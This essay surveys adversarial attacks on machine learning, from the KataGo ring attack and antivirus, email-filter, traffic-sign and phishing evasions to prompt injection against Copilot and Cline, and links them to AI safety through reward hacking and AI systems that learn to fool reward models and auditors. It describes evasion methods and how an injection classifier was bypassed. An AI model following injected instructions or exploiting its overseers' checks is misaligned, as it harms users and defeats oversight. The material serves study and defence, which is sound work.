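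Image classifiers are an awkward test of this because people decide which label is correct, whereas in the board game Go the rules decide who has won. Go programs have been stronger than the best human players since the mid-2010s, and KataGo, which learned largely by playing against itself, is among the strongest. In 2022 Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained another program solely to beat KataGo.

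Their program trained by playing repeatedly against a fixed copy of KataGo. It could use KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies, but not the network's gradient. It won more than 97 per cent of its games against KataGo, even when KataGo searched far enough ahead to play at a superhuman level. Training it took about 14 per cent of the computing used to train KataGo.

The adversarial program could beat KataGo even though it lost to amateurs. It led KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then slowly surrounded and captured the ring, which KataGo did not defend until it was too late. One of the researchers, a strong amateur, learned the method and used it to beat superhuman programs without help from a computer.

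An earlier version of the attack won by getting KataGo to end the game too soon under an unusual scoring rule. Many Go players fairly objected that this was not a real defeat. The objection doesn't apply to the ring attack, in which KataGo loses a large group of stones that a competent player would have saved.

Go should be a favourable setting for a defence, because the rules are exact and the program is extremely strong and can generate as many training games as needed. KataGo's developers added positions from the attack to its training. Tom Tseng and colleagues tested that version in 2024, along with two other defences. One repeatedly trained an attacker and then trained KataGo against it. The other replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a transformer, the design that language models use. Some of these defences stopped the attacks already known, but newly trained attackers won most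 of their games against each defence, usually with another version of the ring.

These results show that a program can be far better than any person at a task and still have a weakness that a program trained with less computation can find. Training against known attacks may not remove the weakness, and image classifiers trained against a weak attack also remained vulnerable. The results come from one game and mostly from one family of programs, so they can't show that greater playing strength never helps against attacks.

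### Testing the safeguards of language models

Published safeguards for large language models have repeatedly failed when researchers tested them adaptively, much as the image defences did in 2018. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that research on attacks and defences has become harder to do well since it turned to these models. The group includes Carlini, who helped break both distillation and the ICLR defences.

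Everybody agrees on what counts as a successful attack on an image classifier, because the label is either right or wrong, but whether a piece of text is harmful is a matter of judgement. People without expert knowledge have trouble deciding whether dangerous-looking instructions would work. Researchers often use another language model as the judge, but some of these automatic judges count any answer other than a refusal as harmful. A defence that filters text in much the same way as the judge can also get a nearly perfect score while missing the same cases that the judge misses.

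Attacks meant to elicit harmful answers also have no natural counterpart to the norm bound used for images. Researchers limit changes to an image because its correct label depends on what it shows, so replacing a cat with a dog isn't an attack. A harmful answer is unacceptable whatever the input, so any input may count as an attack. This makes defences difficult to compare, since each may have been tested against different attacks.

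The search for the worst case has become less reliable too. On images, a program that follows the gradient finds stronger attacks than a person can. Text consists of separate symbols, which can't change by tiny amounts, and Rando and colleagues report that skilled people still find better attacks than automated methods do. This also limits defences, because adversarial training needs a fast, strong attack that can run millions of times, and nobody has one for language models.

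A defender also has to show that the defended model is still useful. For an image classifier, accuracy on ordinary images is enough to show this. A language model has no fixed list of tasks, so no single figure can measure its usefulness. Companies also keep many leading language models closed and change them without notice, so a second team may be unable to repeat a test on the same system.

Rando and colleagues present this as a position, not a measurement, and they mainly complain that nobody can tell how much progress there has been. A company can still respond to attacks, for instance by closing accounts or updating a filter the same day, whereas a classifier on a leaderboard stays fixed. But estimating the losses from attacks, as Amer and colleagues propose, requires knowing how often attackers succeed, which these difficulties make hard to find out.

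## Reports from deployed systems and surveys of practitioners

Most of the experiments on attacks and defences used models that the researchers had trained or downloaded themselves. The maker of a deployed product, by contrast, usually keeps the model secret and surrounds it with other software, and some attackers are motivated by money.

Reports about deployed systems describe researchers' tests of products, evasion by criminals, and incidents in which someone lost money or data. Writers often group all three together as "real-world attacks". The researchers' tests are by far the best documented.

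### Tests of two security products

In July 2019 Skylight Cyber, an Australian security company, announced a way to get malware past CylancePROTECT, an antivirus product that used a neural network to distinguish malicious programs from harmless ones. Skylight's researchers had noticed that the product's model was strongly biased towards one video game. They added strings of text from the game to the end of malicious files. The files did the same harm as before, but the model now scored them as safe. SC Media traced the bias to Cylance's programmers, who had put some of the game's files on a list of trusted programs, perhaps to prevent false alarms.

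Estimates of the success rate differ. Skylight claimed, in an account reproduced by the AI Incident Database, that its method worked on all of the top ten malicious programs of May 2019 and on close to 90 per cent of a larger sample of 384. The CERT Coordination Center's *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019) cites a reported rate of about 85 per cent and a rate of 50 per cent in Cylance's internal tests. Cylance disputed Skylight's description of the method as a "universal bypass". Even at 50 per cent, an attacker with little skill could disguise a file by adding text to it, without rewriting the program.

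Cylance sent its customers a patch three days after the announcement. The patch added checks for tampering, changed the model to detect when a few features counted for too much, and removed the features that were easiest to manipulate. Cylance considered the problem fully solved. CERT/CC expected the patch to stop Skylight's particular strings but thought that the remaining features "almost certainly provide adequate freedom for tampering". CERT/CC inferred this from successful attacks on face recognition and on image recognition for cars. It knew of no public evidence on whether the structure of program files makes such attacks harder.

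Fourteen years after Lowd and Meek wrote about padding spam with innocent words, much the same trick worked on a commercial neural network.

Researchers at Silent Break Security attacked Proofpoint's email filter by training a surrogate of it, much as Biggio and colleagues did with a PDF detector in an early experiment. The filter wrote its scores into the headers of the emails it processed. The researchers collected these scores, trained a copy of the model on them, and used the copy to work out what kinds of email the filter scored favorably. According to AVID (2023), a database of AI vulnerabilities, they could then write malicious emails that the live system did not detect. The scores gave them much more information than the yes-or-no answers available to Lowd and Meek's spammer.

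MITRE listed the weakness as *CVE-2019-20634* in the public catalogue that security teams use to track software flaws. Proofpoint replied, in *Response to CVE-2019-20634* (2020), that the engine commonly works alongside another scoring service, so an email that did well with one might still fail with the other. The researchers had shown that a surrogate could work against a commercial filter, but an attacker would have to get past every part of a customer's defences.

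### From altered signs to commercial cars

Researchers have run similar tests on carmakers' systems. In March 2019 Tencent Keen Security Lab, the security research group of the Chinese internet company Tencent, published *Experimental Security Research of Tesla Autopilot* (2019), a study of the driver-assistance system in a Tesla Model S. Song reports in *Tencent lab publishes findings on Tesla Autopilot flaws* that the lab found flaws in the vision system that controls the automatic wipers and in the system that recognises lanes. The lab also steered the car with a wireless gamepad, but only after breaking into the car's computer, so that result was conventional hacking.

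The lane result drew the most attention. Pandaily's *Tencent Keen Security Lab Proves Tesla Autopilot Can be Tricked* (2019) reports that the lab placed stickers on the road and got the car to enter the lane for oncoming traffic. According to the South China Morning Post, Tesla told the lab that this was "not a real-world concern" because a driver should always be ready to take over with the steering wheel or brakes. That answer depends on an attentive driver, so it would not apply to a car without one.

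*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported that specially printed signs consistently fooled a commercial car in real driving conditions. The researchers made the signs without access to the car's model and claimed that theirs was the first successful physical attack on a commercial classifier. Because they reported results for only one car, the study doesn't show how common the weakness is.

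Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested four cars in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, presented at a security conference in 2025. The cars were four of these five models: the 2023 Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra and Mazda CX-30, and the 2024 Hyundai Tucson. Under an agreement with the manufacturers, the researchers did not reveal which model they had left out or which results belonged to which car. One car recognised only stop signs, two recognised only speed-limit signs, and one recognised both.

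Wang and colleagues rebuilt three published attacks that hide a sign from the car: one from 2018 by Eykholt and colleagues (who had earlier made the altered stop sign), one from 2019 by Zhao and colleagues, and one from 2022 by Jia and colleagues. They computed each attack's pattern on two public models, printed it, and stuck it on a sign. They drove each car towards the sign at 5 miles per hour across the roof of a parking structure on sunny afternoons, three times for each combination. They counted an attack as successful if the car failed to display the sign to the driver when it should have.

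| Attack | Success on other models in the original paper | Combinations that worked on commercial cars |
|---|---|---|
| Eykholt and colleagues, 2018 | 18.9% | 1 of 10 |
| Zhao and colleagues, 2019 | 46.1% | 1 of 10 |
| Jia and colleagues, 2022 | 89.8% | 0 of 10 |
| All three | 51.6% | 2 of 30 |

The two combinations that worked succeeded on all three runs. Both hid the stop sign from the same car, the one that recognised both types of sign, but neither type of attack hid the speed-limit sign from it. The attack with the best published record failed in every test, although Jia and colleagues had reported fooling a commercial vehicle with it. Poor copying of the attacks probably does not explain the failures, because when Wang and colleagues tested their versions on the models used to compute them, the success rates were close to the published ones or higher.

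They suggest that one reason is memory. In three of the four cars, a sign shown for one second stayed in the system's memory for at least a minute after the researchers had hidden it, until the car drove past where the sign had been. To hide a sign from such a car, an attack has to work every time the car might detect the sign. If there are ten such moments, and the attack has an independent 90 per cent chance of working at each, it hides the sign for the whole approach only 35 per cent of the time (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35). Memory helps an attacker who wants the car to see a sign that isn't there. A fake sign with only a 10 per cent chance of fooling the car at each of the ten moments would succeed at least once in 65 per cent of approaches.

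Earlier researchers had usually averaged success over video frames or distances, which ignores this difference. When Wang and colleagues recalculated some of the published attacks to allow for memory, success rates of roughly 50 to 90 per cent fell to 6.6 per cent or less, even when the attacker had full knowledge of the model. Allowing for memory also reduced the benefit of one design for fake signs, which had raised average success by 22 percentage points on the old measure but raised the rate only from 98.2 to 100 per cent on the new one.

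Memory can't fully explain the results on the cars, however, because all six attacks on stop-sign recognition failed on the car without memory, and the car that the attacks fooled had it. The manufacturers' models may differ from the public ones in ways that prevent transfer. Wang and colleagues could not inspect the systems to check, and they don't know why one car was more vulnerable than the models in the original papers.

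The researchers also estimate that their results apply to at least a third of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. That figure counts every car sold by five brands, though they tested only one model from each of four brands. They also ran few tests, so an attack that failed three times out of three could still work a quarter of the time. The study is still the best evidence on the subject, and it suggests that an attacker who copies a published pattern will usually fail but may occasionally find a car on which it works every time. An attacker who could buy the car and experiment on it would have better odds than these tests suggest.

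### What "real-world" means in MITRE ATLAS

ATLAS, the best-known collection of attacks on AI systems, is kept by MITRE, a non-profit organisation that runs research centres for the US government. MITRE modelled it on ATT&CK, its catalogue of the methods intruders use against ordinary computer systems. An early version, the *Case Studies Page*, had 11 cases and said that attacks were "being seen in-the-wild". By November 2025 ATLAS had 42 cases, according to Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained*.

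Many of the cases in these totals are tests, although people often cite the totals as counts of attacks by real adversaries. Tidjon and Khomh (2022), for example, based a study of threats on 89 "real-world ML attack scenarios" from ATLAS and other sources. The Cylance and Proofpoint cases are both in ATLAS, and copies of their records at PromptRiskDB, *Bypassing Cylance's AI Malware Detection* and *ProofPoint Evasion*, label both as exercises. In each case, researchers attacked a real product and published their methods.

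Another exercise shows that the gradient is useful in practice when the attacker has the model. A red team, a group that attacks its own side's systems to find weaknesses, targeted a service running on Microsoft's Azure platform. According to PromptRiskDB, the team had the model and its data, so it could compute adversarial examples offline, and these worked when sent to the live service. An outsider would first have to steal the model or build a good surrogate.

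People outside research and testing carried out the attacks in three of the 11 early cases. Two of the three were poisoning attacks, which corrupt what a system learns. In one, Twitter users taught Microsoft's chatbot Tay to post abuse. In the other, someone uploaded altered malware samples to VirusTotal, a service that security companies use to share suspicious files.

The third caused the clearest financial harm. Two people in China got through the face-recognition check of a local tax system by replacing the camera feed with videos made from photographs of other people. They set up a shell company, issued false invoices, and collected $77 million in a scheme that began in 2018. But the videos, like the fake fingerprints of 2002, were copies of real features, so it is doubtful that they exploited a weakness in what the model had learned.

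### How criminals evade a phishing detector

*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2023) examined whether criminals use the methods that researchers study. The six researchers, from universities and companies, first searched the AI Incident Database and found no evidence of a real incident caused by adversarial examples or involving gradients. They then obtained data from a security company that uses deep learning to detect phishing sites, which imitate a bank or another trusted company to steal passwords.

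In July 2022, the detector was uncertain about roughly 9,000 pages, which experts had to check by hand. Most were unlike anything in its training data. Apruzzese and colleagues selected 100 phishing pages from the rest, and two researchers noted how each one might have confused the detector. *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?* (Yuan, Hao and colleagues, 2024) reprints the results. The researchers noted a change in the style of the company's name on 25 pages, a blurred logo on 23 and cropping on 20. The name was missing from 16 and the logo from 13. Other pages had stretched logos or patterned backgrounds. Including these, the counts add up to 147 because many pages combined several methods.

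None of these methods requires a gradient or any knowledge of the model. Some may not have been intended to fool it, since a criminal can blur a logo by copying it badly. Apruzzese and colleagues say that most of the detector's failures came from "natural" changes that its developers could not have predicted. *Evaluating the Effectiveness and Robustness of Visual Similarity-based Phishing Detection Models* (2024) also found that removing the logo defeats detectors that depend on logos to identify the imitated brand.

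Criminals still use the method that spammers used against filters in 2004. CyberScoop's *Here's how attackers are getting around phishing defenses* reports that Egress, an email security company, found that attackers add harmless text and links to phishing emails to get them past filters that analyse language.

A phishing page also has to deceive a person, which limits how much its designer can alter it to evade a detector. Yuan and colleagues showed screenshots of web pages to 470 people and asked which were genuine. Half saw ordinary phishing pages among the genuine ones. The others saw phishing pages that had evaded a detector, some made by the researchers and some taken from Apruzzese's 100. Three of the researchers' four alterations, including a new background image, deceived people about as well as ordinary phishing pages did. Spelling mistakes gave pages away more often. The pages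 from Apruzzese's 100, which criminals had made, were also easier to spot than ordinary phishing pages, so getting past the detector may have meant deceiving fewer people. The participants knew they were looking for phishing, and people who are not looking for it would probably do worse.

### Why attackers may not need gradients

Apruzzese and colleagues argue that attackers prefer simple methods because they take fewer resources. They examined a 2021 contest in which teams tried to get phishing pages past a detector with as few queries as possible. The winning team needed 320 queries but was the last to submit its solution. The third-placed team used 608 and was the first to finish. Both teams relied on their knowledge of phishing and used no optimisation. Researchers usually measure the effort an attack takes by counting queries, but a criminal might prefer to send 288 more and finish sooner.

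Deployed systems also contain more than one model. Facebook's spam detection had four layers when Apruzzese and colleagues described it. The upper layers, which didn't necessarily use machine learning, blocked most attacks, including those that depended on sending large numbers of queries. Deep learning was most useful in the last layer, which few events reached. Attackers couldn't easily train a surrogate model, because the system didn't respond at once and they might not know which layer had blocked a message or even that a model was involved.

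Research has paid little attention to such systems. Apruzzese and colleagues counted 88 papers on attacks against machine learning among 1,549 papers at four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021, and 78 of those 88 covered only deep learning. Three gave any cost in dollars, and none counted the attacker's labour.

The argument has since spread to other areas. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), a paper on systems that look for intruders in network traffic, repeats that there is no concrete evidence of a real intruder using gradients to avoid detection. It adds that outsiders can't normally see or query such a system, and that the features of network traffic constrain one another, which leaves less room for manipulation. But this conclusion suits the paper's proposal to do without a special defence.

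Attackers could still fool the models without gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) uses a gradient to choose which positions in a file to change, but notes that a criminal could instead try random changes and keep the best. The gradient only speeds up the search for an existing weakness. Under Goodfellow's broad definition, a page with a deliberately blurred logo is also an adversarial example.

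The evidence about criminals may also miss the best attacks. Yuan and colleagues describe the 9,000 pages as ones the detector had missed, but Apruzzese and colleagues describe them in their slides as cases where the detector was uncertain. If the slides are right, the sample favours clumsy attacks, because the experts saw only the uncertain cases. A page pushed well past the boundary, as in the attack by Biggio and colleagues, would get a confident "harmless" and never reach them.

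Incident databases have a similar gap, because people can report only the evasions they notice. A bank that discovers one has good reasons to keep quiet, since publicity would embarrass it and might help other criminals. Researchers' tests have the opposite bias, because a failed attack on a famous product, unlike a successful one, usually doesn't lead to a conference talk. Wang and colleagues' 28 failures are valuable partly because such results seldom appear in print. Near the end of their slides, Apruzzese and colleagues say of their title's claim that real attackers don't compute gradients, "We cannot prove it (yet)".

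### What practitioners report

Surveys have mostly measured awareness of attacks, though they could also reveal attacks that companies don't publish. Kumar, Nyström and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, interviewed people at 28 organisations about how they protected their models. Eighteen of the organisations had more than 1,000 employees. Ten relied on machine-learning services from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google, and only two had built their systems from scratch. Twenty-five said they lacked the right tools to secure their machine-learning systems. Interviewees worried most about poisoning attacks. The sample left out start-ups and leaned towards organisations with a strong interest in security, which were probably better prepared than most.

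In *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022), Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues surveyed 139 practitioners about the attacks they had encountered and their concerns. No factor in the sample predicted which organisations would face threats. Organisations that had faced threats or expected to become targets had more defences in place. Practitioners' knowledge of the subject also affected how they judged the danger. Grosse and colleagues cite an earlier set of 15 interviews that found evidence of rudimentary attacks.

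When researchers asked practitioners about securing their models, one replied "Why do so?", which became the title of a 2022 paper and helped to prompt Apruzzese's project. Practitioners may know from experience that adversarial attacks are rare and that other threats deserve the money, or they may never have looked for such attacks. *Comparative Insights* cites 72 interviews that favour the second explanation. In them, Boenisch and colleagues found low awareness of security and privacy threats and a tendency to put a working product first.

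Later surveys have tried to measure more than awareness. *Towards more Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023) asked 271 practitioners how they used AI and compared their answers with the assumptions behind the six most studied attacks. Every attack was possible in some organisation, but researchers often assumed the attacker had information that outsiders seldom have. *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (2026) set out to test whether a person's concern about attacks depends on their background in security, machine learning or privacy.

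Surveys of this kind cannot measure how often attacks occur, because the respondents volunteered and could report only the attacks they had noticed. Some may not have been free to disclose the attacks they knew about.

### Prompt injection

Attackers can exploit language models through prompt injection, which requires neither gradients nor altered images. They hide an instruction in text that the model will read, such as an email or a web page, and the model follows it as if it came from the user. The attack is more dangerous when the model can search private files or run commands.

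In June 2025 the security company Aim Security disclosed a flaw it named EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers questions using a company's emails and documents. An attacker could send an employee an email containing instructions for Copilot. If Copilot later drew on that email to answer a question, the instructions could make it send confidential material to the attacker, without the employee clicking on anything. Microsoft had a classifier meant to catch such instructions, but Aim's researchers got past it by wording the email as though the instructions were for a person. Microsoft fixed the flaw and said no customers had been affected. Like the Cylance case, this was a test of a product by researchers.

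In February 2026, an attacker used a stolen credential to release an unauthorised version of Cline, a programming assistant. This version installed another AI program on users' computers, and people downloaded it about 4,000 times before the company behind Cline withdrew it. The added program was not malicious, but the attacker could have chosen one that was. The company had been using a language model to sort problem reports, which anyone could post on its public project page. About a week before the release, the security researcher Adnan Khan published a warning that instructions placed in a report could take over this model and lead an attacker to the credentials for releasing new versions of Cline. Khan believes that the attacker had found his test of the flaw and copied it.

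Both attacks fit Goodfellow's definition, since someone designed an input to make a learned model err, but the errors differ. A network that labels a panda "gibbon" has misclassified the picture, whereas Copilot could interpret the email correctly and still err by following a stranger's instructions. NIST's 2025 classification accordingly lists prompt injection separately from evasion.

A closer parallel to prompt injection in conventional software is SQL injection, in which an attacker types a database command into a box meant for a name, and a badly written program runs it. Programmers can prevent this by sending the command and the name to the database separately, so that the database never treats the name as a command. A language model, however, receives its instructions and the text it is working on as one sequence of words. Developers can mark which part is which and train the model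 to follow the marks, but training only makes the model less likely to obey the wrong part. The old fault of confusing data with commands is harder to fix in language models because a learned model has to tell them apart. A developer can add a second model to detect injected instructions, as Microsoft did, but attackers can evade this classifier the same way they evade spam filters.

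## How researchers and governments came to treat the attacks as a safety concern

In the mid-2010s, AI safety researchers mostly worried about systems that do harm because their designers gave them the wrong goal. Computer security, by contrast, deals with people who try to make a system fail. Over the next few years researchers brought the two subjects together, partly by reconsidering who or what the attacker might be.

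### Accidents without an attacker

Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) argued in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* that researchers could study safety in the machine-learning systems of the day without speculating about superintelligence. They wrote about accidents, which they defined as "unintended and harmful behavior" that may emerge from poor design.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" illustrates five kinds of accident with an imaginary cleaning robot. The robot might knock over a vase because that is the quickest way across the room. If it earns a reward for seeing no mess, it might switch off its cameras. It might put a wet mop in an electrical socket while trying out ways to clean. Its owners might be unable to check its work often enough to correct it. Methods it learned in an office might be dangerous in a factory.

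The move from office to factory is an example of distributional shift, in which a system meets inputs unlike those it learned from. Adversarial examples also break the assumption that new inputs will resemble the training data, but no attacker chooses the inputs in the cases that Amodei and colleagues discuss. For example, a speech recogniser trained on clean recordings does badly on noisy ones and often assigns high confidence to its mistakes. Amodei and colleagues mention attackers separately, in a list of related problems near the end, where they ask "What can a malicious adversary do to a ML system?" The works they cite there include a 2010 paper by Marco Barreno and colleagues, the group that had classified attacks on learned filters in 2006, so safety researchers knew of at least some of the older security work.

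Amodei and colleagues discuss adversarial examples under reward hacking, the problem illustrated by the robot that closes its eyes. A robot that learns by trial and error needs a reward for each result. If the reward depends on something abstract, such as whether a room is tidy, the developer may have to train a network to compute it, and that network can have adversarial examples too. The robot may then stumble on a scene that the network scores highly even though the room is a mess. The researchers describe such a system as having "an adversarial relationship with its reward function" and suggest adversarial training as a partial remedy.

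Nobody in this example wants the reward network to fail. The robot's learning procedure finds the network's mistakes because they pay.

### OpenAI's reasons for studying the attacks

In February 2017, OpenAI called adversarial examples "a concrete problem in AI safety", echoing the title of the 2016 paper. It argued that the problem was hard enough to deserve a serious effort and that researchers could make progress on it in the short term.

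People usually took AI safety to mean ensuring that learning systems much more intelligent than humans would behave as their designers intended. No laboratory had such a system to experiment on. But a classifier that labels a panda "gibbon" already does something its designers didn't intend, and anyone with a trained network can study it. OpenAI also pointed to systems that act, such as game-playing programs. Changes too subtle for a person to notice could make a program move its paddle down in Pong when it should have moved up, or interfere with its ability to spot enemies in another game.

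This is a reason to study the attacks even if no criminal ever uses them. But it relies on an analogy between a model that misclassifies a picture and an intelligent system that has the wrong goal, and OpenAI offered no evidence that solving one problem would help with the other.

In May 2017 the Future of Life Institute, an organisation concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published Viktoriya Krakovna's conference report on attacks and defences, *Machine Learning Security at ICLR 2017*. Krakovna worried that attacks might stop self-driving cars from recognising pedestrians, but she was encouraged that a particular wrong label seldom transfers from one model to another. If one model mislabelled an altered school bus as a crocodile, another had at most a 4 per cent chance of doing the same. She thought attackers were still ahead but that defenders were "starting to catch up".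 Within a year, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner had wholly or partly broken most of the defences they examined from the next ICLR.

### Doubts about the threat model

Many papers on defences presented small changes to images as a danger to real products. Gilmer, Adams, Goodfellow and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, asked which real attacker would be limited to such changes. Justin Gilmer had also led the study of concentric spheres.

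"Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research" found that well over fifty recent papers had used much the same rules, in which the attacker receives a randomly chosen input and may change it by no more than a set amount, ε. It then sorted attackers by the limits they would face in real situations.

| What limits the attacker | Example |
|---|---|
| Nobody must be able to tell the input from the original | No convincing case found |
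| The original content must survive | Streaming a pay-per-view boxing match past a copyright filter |
| The input must not look or sound suspicious | Hiding a command to a voice assistant in an advertisement |
| The input must deliver a certain kind of content | Spam that still advertises, or malware that still works |
| Nothing | Unlocking a stolen phone that recognises its owner's face |

People watching an illegal stream will tolerate a cropped picture or a wide border, so the pirate has no reason to keep changes to the video small. Most of the examples that researchers had used to justify their rules had similar flaws. Someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over or cover it with a bag, which works from every angle and in any light and requires no knowledge of machine learning. A driver who alters a licence plate to confuse a traffic camera only makes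 it more likely that a person will look at the photograph.

Gilmer and colleagues also argued that a defence can make a system less secure. An attacker who is free to choose the input can submit ordinary images until the model gets one wrong. Many defences raise the error rate on ordinary images, so they help this attacker.

They also tested the network by Madry and colleagues, then the best defence on MNIST digits. They reduced its accuracy to zero by altering only the background, which left the digit easy to read. In another attack, which drew a line across the image at a random angle, the attacker needed no access to the network's design or weights and typically found an error within six tries.

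These tests show how limited robustness within a norm bound is, but they don't refute the network's designers, who had promised only that. Later evidence also supports the complaint about realism. Most published sign attacks failed on commercial cars, and the criminals in the phishing study blurred logos without computing adversarial perturbations.

Goodfellow accepted much of this. In his 2018 lecture he called the norm-bounded game "the drosophila of adversarial machine learning", after the fruit fly that geneticists breed because it is convenient. He said the game was "not a current, applied security problem". He had hoped that some simple method would win the game and also protect models against inputs that the game leaves out. Instead, the best results came from training directly on the game's measure, and the protection did not extend beyond the bound.

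In a footnote to the joint paper, he disagreed with his co-authors and defended work on small changes as basic research that might matter for security later. He also objected to judging security by how many inputs a model gets wrong, because an attacker cares more about whether an error is easy to find, works every time and transfers to other models. The fast gradient sign method, for example, easily finds errors on most undefended networks, although the points it can reach have zero volume in the space of possible inputs.

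Goodfellow's lecture gives another reason for the research, which doesn't depend on attackers. He thinks classifiers often get the right answer for the wrong reason, and that adversarial examples expose this. He compares these classifiers to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading the questioner's body language.

Gilmer and colleagues exempt the early work on spam and malware from their criticism, because those researchers had given realistic reasons for the limits they put on attackers. Gilmer and colleagues also quote with approval Biggio and Roli's complaint that the newer research on defences had developed with little connection to the older work.

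### Attackers join the agenda

John Schulman and Jacob Steinhardt, who had co-written *Concrete Problems*, helped draw up a new list in *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021). The paper divided the field into robustness, monitoring, alignment and "external safety", which means using machine learning to reduce risks such as cyberattacks on the systems themselves. It placed both rare events and adversaries under robustness, and so treated attacks, which *Concrete Problems* had listed among neighbouring subjects, as part of safety itself.

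The group reported that "defenses are currently struggling to keep pace with attacks", and its advice incorporates much of the 2018 criticism. The group asks researchers to study changes that people can see and attacks that the defender hasn't specified in advance. It also points to advantages that real defenders may have but that the usual tests leave out. A car has several cameras, and an attack that fools one may produce an image inconsistent with the others. A company can keep its model private and limit queries, which may make defence practical even where nobody can protect a published model.

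Hendrycks and colleagues hope that training a system to withstand the worst attacks an adversary can devise may also help it withstand events that are merely rare, but they don't show that it will. Rotated signs and signs printed on shirts are rare events, and neither resembles the small pixel changes used in most adversarial training.

They also expect software safety methods to fail on learned models, whose errors are hard to locate and patch, just as the methods for electromechanical hardware failed to carry over to the new problems that software raised. Machine learning would therefore need safety methods of its own. They want the work to start early, because designers make most of the decisions that determine a system's safety early in its development. The internet's designers left security until later, and decades of patches haven't made up for it.

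### How far the failures were unforeseen

OpenAI had made a related argument in 2017, writing that attackers could break many modern algorithms "in surprising ways". Gilmer and colleagues had doubts about threat models, but they thought learned models were worth studying because they may fail in ways that "do not follow historical patterns of human, or even software, failures".

The earlier security work supports part of this. The researchers expected opponents to evade many kinds of learned model, but none of them predicted that an accurate classifier of ordinary photographs would misclassify altered images that look unchanged.

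So researchers could have expected people to look for failures, even though the form of the failure was surprising. Anyone who had read the spam papers had reason to test a model against deliberate changes before using it where somebody might profit from its mistakes. Gilmer and colleagues add that classifiers people write by hand, rather than train, can also have adversarial examples, and that camouflage and disguises deceive human guards. They see adversarial examples as a case of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being useful once people make it a target.

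### When training is the attacker

The essay *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) also relies on Goodhart's law, and gives the most detailed argument that adversarial attacks matter for the safety of advanced AI. It comes from FAR.AI, a non-profit research organisation whose staff had worked on the attack against the Go program KataGo.

The essay is about alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue what its designers want. The argument has four steps.

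Most plans for aligning a powerful system use other learned models to train or check it. FAR.AI calls the powerful system the main system and the others helpers. In the most familiar case, chatbots, people compare pairs of answers, and a helper called a reward model learns to predict which answers they prefer. Developers then train the chatbot to get high scores from the reward model. The helper is necessary because people can't read and grade every answer the chatbot produces in training.

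Next, training against a helper rewards the main system for exploiting the helper's mistakes. Write v(y) for the true value of an answer y and e(y) for the helper's error on it. The helper's score is then

h(y) = v(y) + e(y).

Training pushes h up, either by finding better answers or by finding answers that the helper overrates. Suppose that there are 10,000 possible answers and the helper scores all but one of them correctly. The best real answer is worth 8 out of 10, and the exception is a string of gibberish that is worth nothing but scores 9.5. The helper's average error is about 0.001, which would look excellent in any ordinary test. Yet a main system that only maximises its score will end up producing the gibberish, because one overrated answer is enough, just as a spammer needs only one message to get through.

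The third step in the argument is that real helpers have such errors. FAR.AI's essay reports that reward models for language give high scores to gibberish, and that developers have to allow for it. It also cites the long failure to secure image classifiers, language models that attackers could exploit even after adversarial training, and KataGo, which began to lose decisively to an attacker that had received as little as 0.3 per cent as much training. The procedures that find adversarial examples are much simpler than the networks they fool, so an attacker doesn't need to be clever.

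A main system can therefore end up misaligned while its helper reports no problem. This can happen even if the designers gave the helper exactly the right aim, because the helper pursues that aim unreliably on the inputs that the main system learns to produce.

How serious this is depends on the way the helper is used. FAR.AI gives its own judgements, which it labels subjective.

| Use of the helper | Main system's ability to exploit it | Incentive to exploit it | Risk |
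|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model that scores the main system | Medium | High | High |
| Oversight, in which AI systems help people judge difficult work | Medium | High | High |
| Learning to imitate human examples | Medium | Low | Low to medium |
| Imitation, then consulting many copies of the result | High | Low | Medium |
| Audit tools that only inspect the main system | Low | Medium | Low to medium |

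A system trained to imitate people has little incentive to fool anyone, because it is trained only to match examples. But it is unlikely to do much better than the people it copies. If it consults copies of itself to improve, one bad answer can lead to errors in the others.

Retraining a system after each failed audit gradually selects for systems that fool the auditor, even though the main system gets no score from the auditor. A company that has spent heavily on a system will be reluctant to discard it after one failure, so it will adjust the training and try again until the system passes. Training the main system directly on the auditor's findings is riskier still. As with the image defences that hid their gradients, the result may be a system that passes the test but is no safer.

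### The authors' odds

The essay estimates when, if ever, researchers will solve adversarial robustness. Transformative AI here means AI powerful enough to reshape the economy and society.

| When researchers solve adversarial robustness | Authors' subjective probability |
|---|---|
| Before transformative AI | 20% |
| After transformative AI | 45% |
| Never | 35% |

These figures are not based on a calculation. They also depend on a lenient definition of "solved", which requires only that nobody can in practice exploit a system to cause a catastrophe. A system would still meet this definition if opponents could always trick it into giving them 10 per cent more in a trade.

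A solution before transformative AI could come from a sudden insight or from steady progress. The authors think one is more likely afterwards, because much more money would then depend on it and AI systems could do some of the research. They compare the search for a solution with cryptography, where code-breakers kept up with code-makers for many decades. Attackers broke the American encryption standard of 1975 by 1999, but its successor of 2001 still appears secure. The argument that the problem will never be solved is that advances in machine learning help attackers as much as defenders, and that general intelligence doesn't reliably protect against manipulation, since some people give everything they own to a cult.

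If the odds are right, there is an 80 per cent chance that helper systems will still be open to attack when transformative AI arrives. The chance of disaster is lower, because a weakness does harm only if the main system finds it and nobody corrects the result in time. Later attempts to harden KataGo failed, which is consistent with this pessimistic forecast, but results from one game are only weak evidence for it.

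### Objections and replies

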